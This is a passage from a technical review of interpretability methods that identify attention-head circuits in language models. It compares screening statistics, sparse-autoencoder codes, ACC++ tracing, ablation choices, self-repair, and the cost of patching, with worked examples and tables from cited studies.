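where $t$ runs over the saved checkpoints. While the number of training tokens doubles, a head with a ratio of 20 adds 19 × 0.69 = 13.2 to its total, and a head with a ratio of 2 adds only 0.69. According to Xu, this ranks heads that keep a high ratio above those that merely start with one.

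Computing the integral requires checkpoints from throughout training and one forward pass over the prompts for each. Xu used 89 checkpoints for one model. OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit, so nobody outside the company can compute the integral for it. For models without checkpoints, Xu suggests using the participation ratio of the final model on several subsets of the prompts.

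### Six training runs of a small model

The best evidence for the participation ratio comes from the 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to recall a codeword. Xu trained it six times with different random seeds and tracked the ratio for all 128 heads. In the run with seed 42, the ratios of four heads in layer 0 rose from around 2 at step 400 to between 22 and 25 by step 1,000, as the model learned the task. Each of the four rose by at least 19.9, and the next largest rise was 12.0.

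Xu then ablated them at step 4,000:

| Heads ablated | Codeword accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.71 |
| The four flagged heads | 0.151 | 1.82 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 0.847 | 1.80 |
| The most important flagged head alone | 0.596 | 1.73 |
| All 16 heads in layer 0 | 0.129 | 3.96 |

Removing the four flagged heads damaged codeword recall nearly as much as removing the whole layer. Removing the four control heads had no effect on recall, although it increased the loss on ordinary text almost as much as removing the flagged heads did. In this model, the participation ratio identified exactly the layer 0 heads that mattered for recall.

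Xu says the signal needs no labels, which is true in that it doesn't use the correct codewords. But Xu read the outputs at the position where the model has to recall the codeword, and looked for changes during the steps when accuracy was rising. A researcher who didn't know what the model was learning, or when, would find the heads harder to spot.

The signal did less well on seed 271, where it flagged four heads in layers 6 and 7. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, while ablating random heads in the same layers left it at 0.518. Xu also ablated the four layer-0 heads that had mattered for seed 42, none of which the signal had flagged here. Accuracy fell to 0.251, slightly lower than when the flagged heads were ablated.

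Xu concludes that both models use the same four layer-0 heads. This would be a strange coincidence if the two runs started from different random weights, since heads with the same number would then have no reason to do the same job in both models. Removing any four layer-0 heads might have hurt the seed-271 model. Xu reports no control for that layer, so we can't tell whether the signal missed four specialised heads or a more general dependence on layer 0.

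The flagged heads were also less distinct for seed 271. Their ratios changed by only 9 to 11, while Xu's upper limit for unflagged heads across the runs is 14. A figure shows that accuracy fell in all six runs when Xu ablated the model's own flagged heads. According to its caption, ablating the heads flagged in another run had no effect, but the result for seed 271 contradicts this.

These experiments selected heads by the spread of the participation ratio (its highest value minus its lowest), not by the integral. The case for the integral comes mainly from a 124-million-parameter model, where Xu reports a "precision" of 97% for the integral's top 30 heads and 93% for the spread's, a difference of one head. In another table, the integral also gets 93%.

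"Precision" here means the share of heads that fit one of six named attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token. It doesn't measure whether the heads affect a particular behaviour. The top six heads by the integral all fit a pattern, and ablating them together cut induction accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% for random heads. But only three of the six were induction heads, and removing any one of the other three lowered accuracy by at most one point. In Pythia 410M, the top 30 included just three of the 11 heads that passed Xu's induction screen, while a random 30 would include about one.

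Xu presents the integral as a general sign of specialisation and recommends combining it with a target-based screen. In the models with about a billion active parameters, the top-ranked heads are mostly general-purpose ones in the first two layers.

### Codes from a sparse autoencoder

O'Neill and Bui developed a more detailed way to compare outputs between prompt sets. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. The procedure is:

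1. Write 250 positive prompts that need the circuit and 250 similar negative ones. Run the model and save every head's output, averaged over token positions.
2. Train the autoencoder on the outputs from ten of these prompts, using a dictionary of 200 directions.
3. Replace each output with a code, the number of the dictionary direction that is most active for it.
4. For each head, count the codes that occur on positive prompts but never on negative ones. This count can also be divided by the number of different codes the head uses.

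Suppose a head uses codes 3, 17, 42 and 88 on positive prompts and codes 3, 17 and 90 on negative ones. Codes 42 and 88 are unique to the positive prompts, so the head scores 2, or 2/5 = 0.4 after dividing by the five distinct codes it uses across both sets.

With the same settings for every task, the AUC was 0.85 on IOI, 0.83 on Greater-Than and 0.92 on docstrings. This table compares several methods on the 26-head IOI circuit:

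| Ranking | Based on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Layer number | Depth only | 0.68 |
| $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ | Sharpness of attention | About 0.71 (estimated) |
| Head importance score | Gradient | 0.73 |
| ACDC | Patching | 0.78 |
| Subnetwork probing | Trained mask over components | 0.80 |
| Difference in average output | Head outputs, 500 examples | 0.80–0.85 |
| Autoencoder codes | Head outputs | 0.85 |

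Statistics of the outputs beat methods based on gradients and patching, perhaps partly because the reference list includes the eight backup name movers. A method that correctly measured their small individual effects would rank them low and get a lower AUC. The table therefore doesn't show that the codes predict causal effects better than a gradient does.

The codes also do little better than the plain difference in averages when there are 500 examples, which GPT-2 small can process in seconds. Their advantage is clearer with ten examples or on the docstring task.

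At the thresholds that best balanced precision and recall, the method selected 40 heads for IOI and 29 for Greater-Than, compared with 26 and nine in the reference circuits. Precision therefore can't exceed 65% for IOI or 31% for Greater-Than. O'Neill and Bui used the known circuits to find these thresholds, which wouldn't be possible for a new behaviour, though they report that the best threshold was about the same for both tasks. The IOI selection includes both negative name movers, which ACDC finds only at a threshold that also admits many irrelevant heads.

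The whole procedure takes a few seconds on GPT-2 small and less than a minute on GPT-2 XL, while ACDC can take hours on GPT-2 small. Writing the negative prompts takes most of the work. For Greater-Than, O'Neill and Bui tried five kinds and got the best results from impossible sentences, such as one about a competition that lasted from 1523 to a year beginning with 14. Sentences with a start year ending in "01" worked less well, probably because the model still has to find a later year, which keeps the circuit active. Unrelated sentences also did considerably worse. O'Neill and Bui again used the known circuit to judge which kind was best.

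Training the autoencoder on more than about ten examples lowered the AUC on both GPT-2 tasks. More data would normally be expected to give a better dictionary, so this result suggests that the method isn't fully understood.

### Tracing the causes of attention

ACC++, a method from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), starts from components with a direct effect on the answer and works backwards, so it can find the heads that direct logit attribution misses. In the toy model, it would start at the name mover and trace what made it attend to "Alice", which leads to head B.

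The method relies on the fact that an attention score is a sum. The residual stream at the attending position is the sum of what earlier components wrote there, $x_i = \sum_c o_c$. A singular value decomposition splits the head's QK part into separate channels, each with a strength $\sigma_k$, a query direction $u_k$ and a key direction $v_k$. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, the score becomes

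$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = \sum_{c}\sum_{k} (o_c^{\top} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_j)$$

Each term is the contribution of one earlier component through one channel. For L9H9 in GPT-2 small, there are 108 earlier heads, nine earlier MLPs and the embedding, with 64 channels each, or about 7,500 terms. ACC++ then does the following:

1. It ranks the terms by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients through the head's softmax. This takes all the competing tokens into account.
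2. It removes the top-ranked terms one at a time and recalculates the weight, until the weight falls below a threshold.
3. It records the components behind the removed terms as causes of the attention.
4. It does the same for what earlier components wrote at the attended tokens, which affects the keys.
5. It repeats the whole procedure for each earlier head it has found, until there are none left to trace.

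All of this uses numbers from one forward pass. Step 2 changes something only in a calculation about one head's attention, and the model never runs again with that change. ACC++ is therefore closer to a causal test than the other statistics here, although it tests effects on attention and not on the answer. Franco and colleagues tested effects on the answer separately, and found that on IOI, removing the signals ACC++ had identified affected performance much more than removing random ones.

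They also compared its circuits with those from path patching, ACDC, EAP and other methods, on IOI, Greater-Than and a pronoun task. They describe the overlap as high but show precision, recall and F1 only in a chart, without stating the values. An average IOI trace in GPT-2 small has 85 nodes and 154 edges, down from 205 and 639 with an earlier version of the method. The earlier 205 nodes outnumber the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs combined, so a component evidently counts once for each place where it acts. The node counts therefore aren't comparable with the 26 heads of the reference circuit.

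Each trace describes a single prompt, and the traces differ systematically. In GPT-2 small, they form two groups according to which name comes first. L9H9 attends to the correct name in both groups, but using different signals. If the correct name is the second of the two, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. If it comes first, L9H9 responds to more general cues about repeated structure. To get one list of heads for the task, a researcher has to trace many prompts and decide how often a head must appear in the traces to be included.

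ACC++ needs no second set of prompts, no training and no gradients through the model, but the researcher has to provide the answer direction and a threshold. Franco and colleagues set the threshold to $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. They chose this range from the distribution of attention weights, but say they don't yet have a principled rule for choosing $k$. A lower $k$ gives a larger circuit. With $k = 2.5$ and 14 tokens, ACC++ removes terms until the attention weight drops below 0.18.

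When an MLP wrote the signal that caused the attention, ACC++ records the MLP but doesn't look for the heads that influenced the MLP. It also traces only the causes of attention, so it would probably miss a head that matters only because it supplies the content a later head copies.

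## Why a head's statistic and its causal effect disagree

Better prompts, targets or token positions would remove some of the errors described so far, but others would remain because a head's effect depends on things that its attention pattern doesn't contain. The ablation and patching results that researchers judge the statistic against can also be wrong, which accounts for some of the disagreements.

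### Two heads with the same attention pattern

Suppose that two heads in the last layer, P and Q, have the same QK part. They then have the same attention pattern on every prompt, with a weight of 0.80 on "Alice" at the end of the IOI sentence. P's OV part turns the vector for "Alice" into one that would raise the logit difference by 2.0 at full attention, so P adds 1.6. Q's OV part writes in a direction that no later component reads. Zeroing P lowers the logit difference by 1.6, while zeroing Q does nothing. (This ignores layer normalisation, which depends on the length of the whole residual stream. Setting Q's output matrix to zero would make the example exact.)

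P and Q have the same KL selectivity, susceptibility and selectivity ratio, and the same value for any other function of the attention pattern. A screen based on these statistics therefore selects both heads or neither at any cut-off, so it is wrong about one of them. Using more prompts or combining several attention statistics won't help. Real heads can come close to this. In the TabPFN study by Gupta and colleagues, two heads in the first layer had the same attention entropy on one task, but only one had a large ablation effect.

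The example doesn't show how often an attention statistic is wrong in practice. P and Q have hand-picked weights, whereas training links the two parts of a real head. Let $L$ be the training loss and $z_{ij}$ the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$. The gradient that trains the QK part is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\, g_{ik}\Big), \qquad g_{ij} = \Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\Big)^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

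If nothing uses the head's output, $\partial L/\partial h_i$ is zero and so is every gradient for the attention scores. Q therefore could not have learned to attend to the correct name while its output was unused. A pattern that fits a task is some evidence that the head's output mattered at some point in training, on some kind of text. The head may no longer matter, or may matter only for other tasks. This is a reason to expect attention and causal effect to be associated, but researchers have to measure how strongly.

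### Sorting the errors by cause

| Error | Cause | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | The head reads an answer that earlier heads have computed | Name movers in the intact Pythia 1B | Ablate the head |
| False positive | The head responds to wording unrelated to the task | Possibly L8H1 in GPT-2 small | Compare two control sets with different wording |
| False positive | The head attends to a sink | 0.90 on a first token with a very short value vector | Measure the length of the head's output |
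| False negative | The head does the same job on both prompt sets | Previous-token heads in IOI | Score attention to a named target on one set |
| False negative | The head changes its target but stays equally sharp | A name mover when "Alice" and "Bob" swap roles | Score attention to a named target |
| False negative | The effect runs through the values | An averaging head, described below | Compare the head's outputs |

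Heads that read an existing answer are hard to rule out from a forward pass, because their attention can track the answer as closely as the attention of the heads that produce it. Differences in wording are easier to check for, but they can also cause large shifts. Suppose that a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the word "store" whenever it occurs in a 15-token prompt and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. On prompts without "store", it attends uniformly. Its KL selectivity is 0.98 on prompts with the word and 0 on the rest. If 80% of the IOI prompts and 40% of the control prompts contain "store", $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ is 0.39. That is about two thirds of the 0.57 scored by the invented name mover that went from three names to "Alice", so a modest imbalance in vocabulary can make a head look like part of the circuit.

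The causes of false negatives overlap. A previous-token head has nearly the same attention pattern on every prompt, but its output depends on which name is at the previous position, so the information that later heads use is in the values.

### Effects that run through the values

The disagreement is clearest in a head that spreads its attention evenly. Suppose a prompt contains 200 symbols, each B or C, and the head puts 1/200 of its weight on each. Before weighting, the value of each B adds 1 to the logit difference, and the value of each C subtracts 1. With 50 Bs and 150 Cs, the head contributes −0.5. With 150 Bs and 50 Cs, it contributes +0.5. The attention pattern is the same in both cases, so every attention statistic is also the same.

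Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used prompts much like these on Pythia-410M. They changed the number of Bs from 50 to 150 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between two answer words, such as "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct, so the experiment tests what influences the model's preference, not whether it can solve a task. For each of four orderings of the symbols, they searched for a small set of heads that carried the effect.

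They then patched the two parts of selected heads separately. One patch gave the heads the attention patterns from the other count and left what they write from each token unchanged, and the other patch did the reverse. If $\Delta$ is the original change in preference and $\Gamma$ is the change that the patch produces, the match is

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

A match of 1 means that the patch reproduces the whole effect.

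| Order of symbols | Heads patched | Pattern only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | L10H2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All Cs first | L19H6, L20H2, L13H5 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | L17H3, L10H2, L15H10 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | L17H3, L14H7, L19H14 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

In three of the four orderings, changing the values reproduced most of the effect and changing the patterns reproduced little. When all the Cs came first, both patches had substantial effects. Where several heads appear in a row, the numbers are for the whole group, so an individual head could behave differently.

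The design probably favours the values, because changing the number of Bs replaces the tokens while the attention pattern stays fixed, as with the averaging head. It also changes where each symbol occurs, so the effect isn't due only to counting. Li and colleagues also chose their initial shortlist by direct logit attribution, which can miss heads that work like the S-inhibition heads.

The two match scores don't add up to 1, because a head's output is a product of attention weights and values. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) deals with this by measuring each change twice, with the other factor as it was before and after, and averaging the results. Suppose a head's weight on one token rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the token's value rises from 1 to 2. The head's contribution goes from 0.2 to 1.6. The change in weight adds 0.6 with the old value and 1.2 with the new one, so its share is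 the average, 0.9. The same calculation gives the value a share of 0.5, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 1.4.

With this method, the preprint finds that function vectors, the task summaries that some heads write, improve with context in the prompt mainly because attention changes. An attention statistic is therefore more likely to find the relevant heads in this case than in the symbol-counting experiment. The dominant kind of change evidently depends on the behaviour, and a researcher studying a new behaviour won't know in advance which kind it is.

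### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had a similar argument earlier about whether attention weights show which input words a prediction depends on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute and reports that Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that a model could make the same predictions with attention weights very different from the ones it had learned. High attention to a word was therefore weak evidence that the prediction depended on it.

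In the example with P and Q, one attention pattern goes with two different effects. Jain and Wallace found the reverse, where different patterns have the same effect. This happens easily when two tokens have similar value vectors, because moving attention weight from one to the other barely changes the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year. According to Kadem and Zheng, the reply's main contribution was to separate plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it describes what the model uses). An attention pattern can have either property without the other. Pythia 1B's L13H1 is a very plausible name mover judging by its attention, but the intact model doesn't seem to depend on it.

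Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses and that researchers need interventions to test them. They also point out that the usual tests of faithfulness assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, an assumption that backup heads violate.

### When the ablation is wrong

An ablation can also fail simply because the code removes the wrong thing. Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* audits one such error, which came from an existing program for GPT-2 small. The program zeroed a head's channels after the output matrix had already mixed all the heads together.

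Suppose a layer has two heads and two output channels. Head 0 writes (3, 1) and head 1 writes (2, 4), so the layer's output is (5, 5). Removing head 0 should leave (2, 4). The faulty program instead sets the first channel of the sum to zero and leaves (0, 5), which removes part of what each head wrote. In GPT-2 small, the program zeroes 64 of the 768 output channels, and all 12 heads contribute to each of them.

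The faulty results barely correlated with the correct ones (0.057 on GPT-2 small and 0.001 on the smaller DistilGPT2), so even an excellent attention statistic would look useless if scored against the faulty results.

Huang also shows how accuracy can hide an effect. In one copying task, each prompt contains four words followed by the first three again, and the model has to produce the fourth. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these prompts right. With the correct ablation, zeroing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, equivalent to a typical probability falling from about 0.44 to 0.29. A word with a probability of 0.29 can still be the model's top prediction, so accuracy might not change. On simple addition, the model got nothing right even before the ablation, so accuracy couldn't fall.

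The five heads clearly affected copying. Huang chose them on half of the prompts and measured their effect on the other half. It was 0.412, compared with an average of 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. It is much less clear whether the effect was specific to copying. Subtracting each head's effect on the addition task left 0.139, and about 8% of random draws scored at least as high (p = 0.078). In a larger run, which Huang had committed to report whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed the same specificity test (p = 0.001).

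Addition is an awkward comparison, because the model never gets the answer right, and a change in that answer's log-probability may have little to do with arithmetic. Still, the five heads in GPT-2 small (L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0) suggest that the ablation measured general damage to the model. Induction heads copy the next word of a repeated sequence, yet none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit is among the five. An induction score would probably select heads such as L5H5, and anyone who took the five as the correct answer would count those heads as false positives.

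### Self-repair

A correct ablation can underestimate a head when later components make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it for whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two quantities, the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit:

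$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

On a million tokens of ordinary text, Pythia-1B partly compensated for the removal of many of its heads, and other models did the same, mostly for heads in later layers. The amount of compensation varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

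Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number and enlarges all the remaining logits. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation of a head in the last layer, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

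If the logit is 15 and the ratio is 1.02, removing a direct contribution of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. A logit difference is much less affected. With the same ratio and GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI, removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers the difference by 0.44.

The backup name movers are an example of repair on a larger scale. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from 2.57. When they also removed the eight backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

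They also give an argument in principle, similar to the one about P and Q but broader. Suppose the logit difference is the larger of two numbers, $\max(a, b)$, with $a = 2$ from a main head and $b = 1$ from a backup. Setting $b$ to zero doesn't change the result, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. A third head that also writes 1 but has no connection to the answer gives the same results on both tests. The backup's role appears only if the experimenter removes the main head first, since setting $b$ to zero then lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0. So neither a gradient nor a single ablation can always identify a circuit head.

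GPT-2 small behaves much like this. The table shows how well each score separates the eight backups from the other heads, leaving out the three name movers:

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Before and after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

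The last row is Gong and colleagues' own method, which ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed. It depends on removing the right heads. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the average AUC fell to 0.40, which is below chance. A researcher therefore needs to know part of the circuit before using the method to find the backup heads.

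In Fields's experiment, the backup heads' attention shifted in the intact model, so an attention statistic may find heads that ablating one head at a time misses.

Researchers disagree about whether backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair is constant opposition that the ablation releases. They studied how models judge statements true or false and gradually changed the signal from one or two important neurons. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the original signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of a later unit $r$ followed a straight line:

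$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ contributes −0.5 in the original model, so it opposes the answer. Once the signal is neutral, it contributes +1. An experimenter who tried only these two settings might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule in both. If $\text{own}_r$ were 1.5 instead, the unit would contribute zero in the original model and would look like Gong and colleagues' dormant backup.

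Across four models with seven to nine billion parameters, 68 of 81 units had a slope clearly different from zero. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes. Since three heads didn't fit and the line holds only between −1 and 1, this is probably not a complete account of self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds more than one kind of self-repair in GPT-2 XL. After it zeroed ten retrieval heads, other components compensated by 0.97 logits. Backup heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this, and some of the rest came from heads that suppressed the answer less than before.

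### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

The size of an ablation effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when the answer is "true" and 4 when it is "false". The useful signal is the difference between 6 and 4, and replacing the output with 5 removes it. Replacing the output with 0 also removes the signal, but changes the output much more. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, outputs of 6, 5 and 4 correspond to $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1, while zero ablation corresponds to $\lambda = -5$, a value the model may never encounter.

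Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a head's output can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts misleading information or a value that later components can't handle. A test of a head's importance should measure deletion, so they replace the output with the constant that harms the model least, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average.

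They compared these methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using counterfactual ablation as the reference. This ablation replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different random names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output from another prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
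| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant than zero removes about 89% of the damage from zero ablation, so most of that damage was spoofing. Zero ablation also ranks components differently, so a statistic that predicted the counterfactual effects perfectly would have a rank correlation of only 0.590 with the effects of zero ablation. These figures cover attention heads and MLPs together, and the correlations for heads alone could be higher or lower.

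Removing a head and restoring it can also give different results. On one of the TabPFN tasks, ablating Head 2 did the most damage in the first layer, but patching it restored the most output at layer 6. On the other task, Gupta and colleagues found that inserting a head's clean output sometimes moved the prediction further from the clean one.

### Interpreting a disagreement

When a head has a striking attention pattern but ablating it has no measured effect, the statistic may have selected an irrelevant head. Alternatively, the head may be relevant, but the ablation missed its effect because other heads compensated, accuracy was too coarse a measure, or the code removed the wrong channels. Measuring the logit difference instead of accuracy, and ablating the head together with known circuit members, can distinguish many of these cases. A null result from a single ablation in an otherwise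 intact model shows only that the model can perform the task without that head under those conditions.

A head can also have a large ablation effect but an unremarkable attention pattern. The head may work through its values, or the ablation may have caused general damage, especially if the head is in the first layers and the experimenter set its output to zero. If the head matters for the task, replacing its output with a mean or counterfactual value should still have an effect. If ablating it does equal damage on unrelated tasks, the head may be important to the model but not specific to the circuit.

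Disagreement over the order of unimportant heads matters little. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with full patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The two top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Most heads probably have effects so close to zero that small errors can reorder them. A rank correlation over all heads could therefore understate how well an attention statistic finds the important ones.

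The definition of the circuit can also limit the score. If a method ranked the 18 non-backup IOI heads first and ordered all other heads at random, its AUC would be 1 against those 18 heads, but only (18 + 8 × 0.5)/26 = 0.85 against the full list of 26, which includes the backups.

This doesn't explain why the AUC for $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ is only about 0.74, since the backup heads probably raise it. $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ fails mainly on early heads whose importance Wang and colleagues showed by patching.

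## Screening first and intervening second

A statistic that misclassifies some heads can still be useful if we use it only to choose which heads to patch. A false positive then leads to one extra patching test, which shows that the head doesn't matter. Kramár and colleagues consider false positives a minor problem for this reason. A false negative is worse because the rejected head is never patched, so the error goes undetected. The value of a screen therefore depends on how many heads it has to keep to miss few circuit members.

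Choosing a circuit by the statistic alone tends to include more components than choosing it by patching. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that fit formulas to data, reports that direct logit attribution consistently produced larger circuits than patching and gave no clear cut-off for what to include.

### What a screen saves

Suppose a model has $H$ heads, $M$ of them in the circuit, and that testing one head costs $c$. A screen costs $s$, keeps a share $f$ of the heads and has recall $r$. Then

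$$\text{total cost} = s + f H c, \qquad \text{members lost} = (1 - r)\,M$$

compared with a cost of $Hc$ for testing every head.

For $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ on the IOI circuit, $H$ is 144, $M$ is 23 and the AUC is about 0.74. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines the distance between the two averages:

$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}) \approx 0.91 \text{ standard deviations}$$

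where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep 90% of the members, the cut-off has to be 1.28 standard deviations below their average, which is 0.37 below the average of the non-members. About 78 of the 121 non-members score above that. Together with 21 members, that leaves 99 heads to patch, so the screen reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 1.5. The screen itself adds only two forward passes, one for each prompt set.

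The same calculation gives the number of heads to patch for other AUCs and recalls:

| AUC | 50% recall | 75% recall | 90% recall | 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 72 | 108 | 130 | 137 |
| 0.74 | 33 | 66 | 99 | 115 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 43 | 72 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 23 | 39 | 52 |

A researcher could do as well as $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ without computing any statistic, by skipping the first four layers and patching every head in layers 4 to 11. This takes 96 tests and finds 20 of the 23 circuit members.

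Screening would also save little time on GPT-2 small. The full set of experiments in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, which ablates all 144 heads, takes about 200 seconds on a laptop-class processor without a GPU, so cutting that by a factor of 1.5 would save roughly a minute.

Screening can eliminate more tests in a larger model, but a weak screen still eliminates the same fraction of them. With 5,120 heads and a circuit of 50, a perfect screen would cut the number of tests by a factor of about 100. A screen with an AUC of 0.74 would still have to keep almost two thirds of the heads to reach 90% recall, so it would again cut the number of tests by a factor of about 1.5.

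### Pairs of heads

Screening reduces the number of tests more for connections than for single heads, since keeping a share $f$ of the heads keeps about $f^2$ of the pairs. Keeping 99 of 144 heads leaves 47% of the pairs, which reduces the number to test by a factor of about 2.1. At 50% recall, the screen keeps 5% of the pairs.

The more heads a connection or route depends on, the more likely the screen is to miss at least one of them. If the screen has 90% recall and keeps each circuit head independently of the others, it keeps both ends of a connection 81% of the time. At 50% recall, that falls to 25%. A complete route in the IOI circuit can run through four heads (previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover). The probability of keeping all four is $0.9^4 = 0.66$ at 90% recall and $0.5^4 = 0.06$ at 50% recall.

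In practice, the losses probably aren't independent. $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ is weakest on early heads, so it could keep most of the connections between late heads and lose nearly all of those at the start of the circuit. When path patching works backwards from the output and the screen has removed a receiver, the search also misses the heads that write to that receiver, unless they write to another head that the search has accepted.

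### Pruning before path patching

Andersen and colleagues tried this two-stage approach with path patching as the second stage. Their main screening score multiplies the size of each weight by how much the activations that enter it differ between clean and corrupted prompts:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corr}} \rVert_2$$

A head that does the same job on both prompts scores close to zero, so they also keep the heads selected by FLAP, an existing pruning method that doesn't compare prompts. They choose the cut-offs by pruning more and more heads and stopping just before performance drops. This pruning is itself an intervention, although it acts on many heads at once.

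On IOI in GPT-2 small, full path patching gave a circuit of 21 heads. The contrastive score kept 22 heads, and 16 of them were in that circuit. FLAP kept 49, including 17 circuit heads. The combined list had 54 heads, including 19 of the 21. The contrastive score's 16 out of 22 looks much better than the estimated nine circuit heads in $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$'s top 23, but the two reference circuits differ.

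The IOI results were worse for the other models. Performance here is the share of the model's logit difference that remains when every head outside the circuit takes its corrupted value.

| Model | Heads kept by the screen | Circuit heads kept | Performance, full search | Performance, screened search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54 of 144 | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| GPT-2 large | 220 of 720 | 53% | 93% | 68% |
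| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 114 of 336 | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 303 of 784 | 74% | 61% | 62% |

Across the five tasks, the screen kept 53% to 100% of the circuit heads, and the two stages together took 2.5 to 15 times less compute than full path patching. Part of this saving probably comes from the screen's errors, because a search that misses half the circuit has fewer receivers to examine. In GPT-2 large, the screened search ended with 92 heads instead of 193.

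Low recall doesn't always harm the final circuit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the screened search found 36 heads instead of 62, but they preserved the same share of the logit difference. Many of the 62 heads were apparently unnecessary by this measure.

### Xu's twofold threshold

Xu suggests ablating every head with a selectivity ratio of at least 2, a much lower cut-off than the 50 used to define the induction circuit. To see how high the ratio gets by chance, Xu also computed it for 500 random target positions per model. In every model, the 99th percentile of these values was below 2.

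Xu reports that this filter keeps 21% to 38% of heads, which would cut the number of tests by a factor of 2.6 to 4.8. By comparison, a screen with an AUC of 0.74 that kept the same share of GPT-2 small's heads would find about half to two thirds of the IOI circuit.

Xu also says that the filter captures 100% of the heads with a ratio of at least 10. This must be true, because any ratio of at least 10 is also above 2. The figure doesn't measure how many causally important heads pass. For example, the filter would reject OLMoE's L3H15, which matters for induction but doesn't show the induction pattern.

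The 21% to 38% figure is also hard to reconcile with the check against random positions. A head with a ratio above 2 must also be above the 99th percentile of the random values, but in OLMo 1B only 4.7% of heads are above that percentile for induction. The larger figure may count heads that pass for any of several targets.

### Bounding what the screen missed

Patching all the rejected heads at once is a quick way to check for missed ones. If the logit difference falls sharply, the screen has missed something. A small change is harder to interpret, because the effects of a missed name mover and a missed negative name mover could cancel out.

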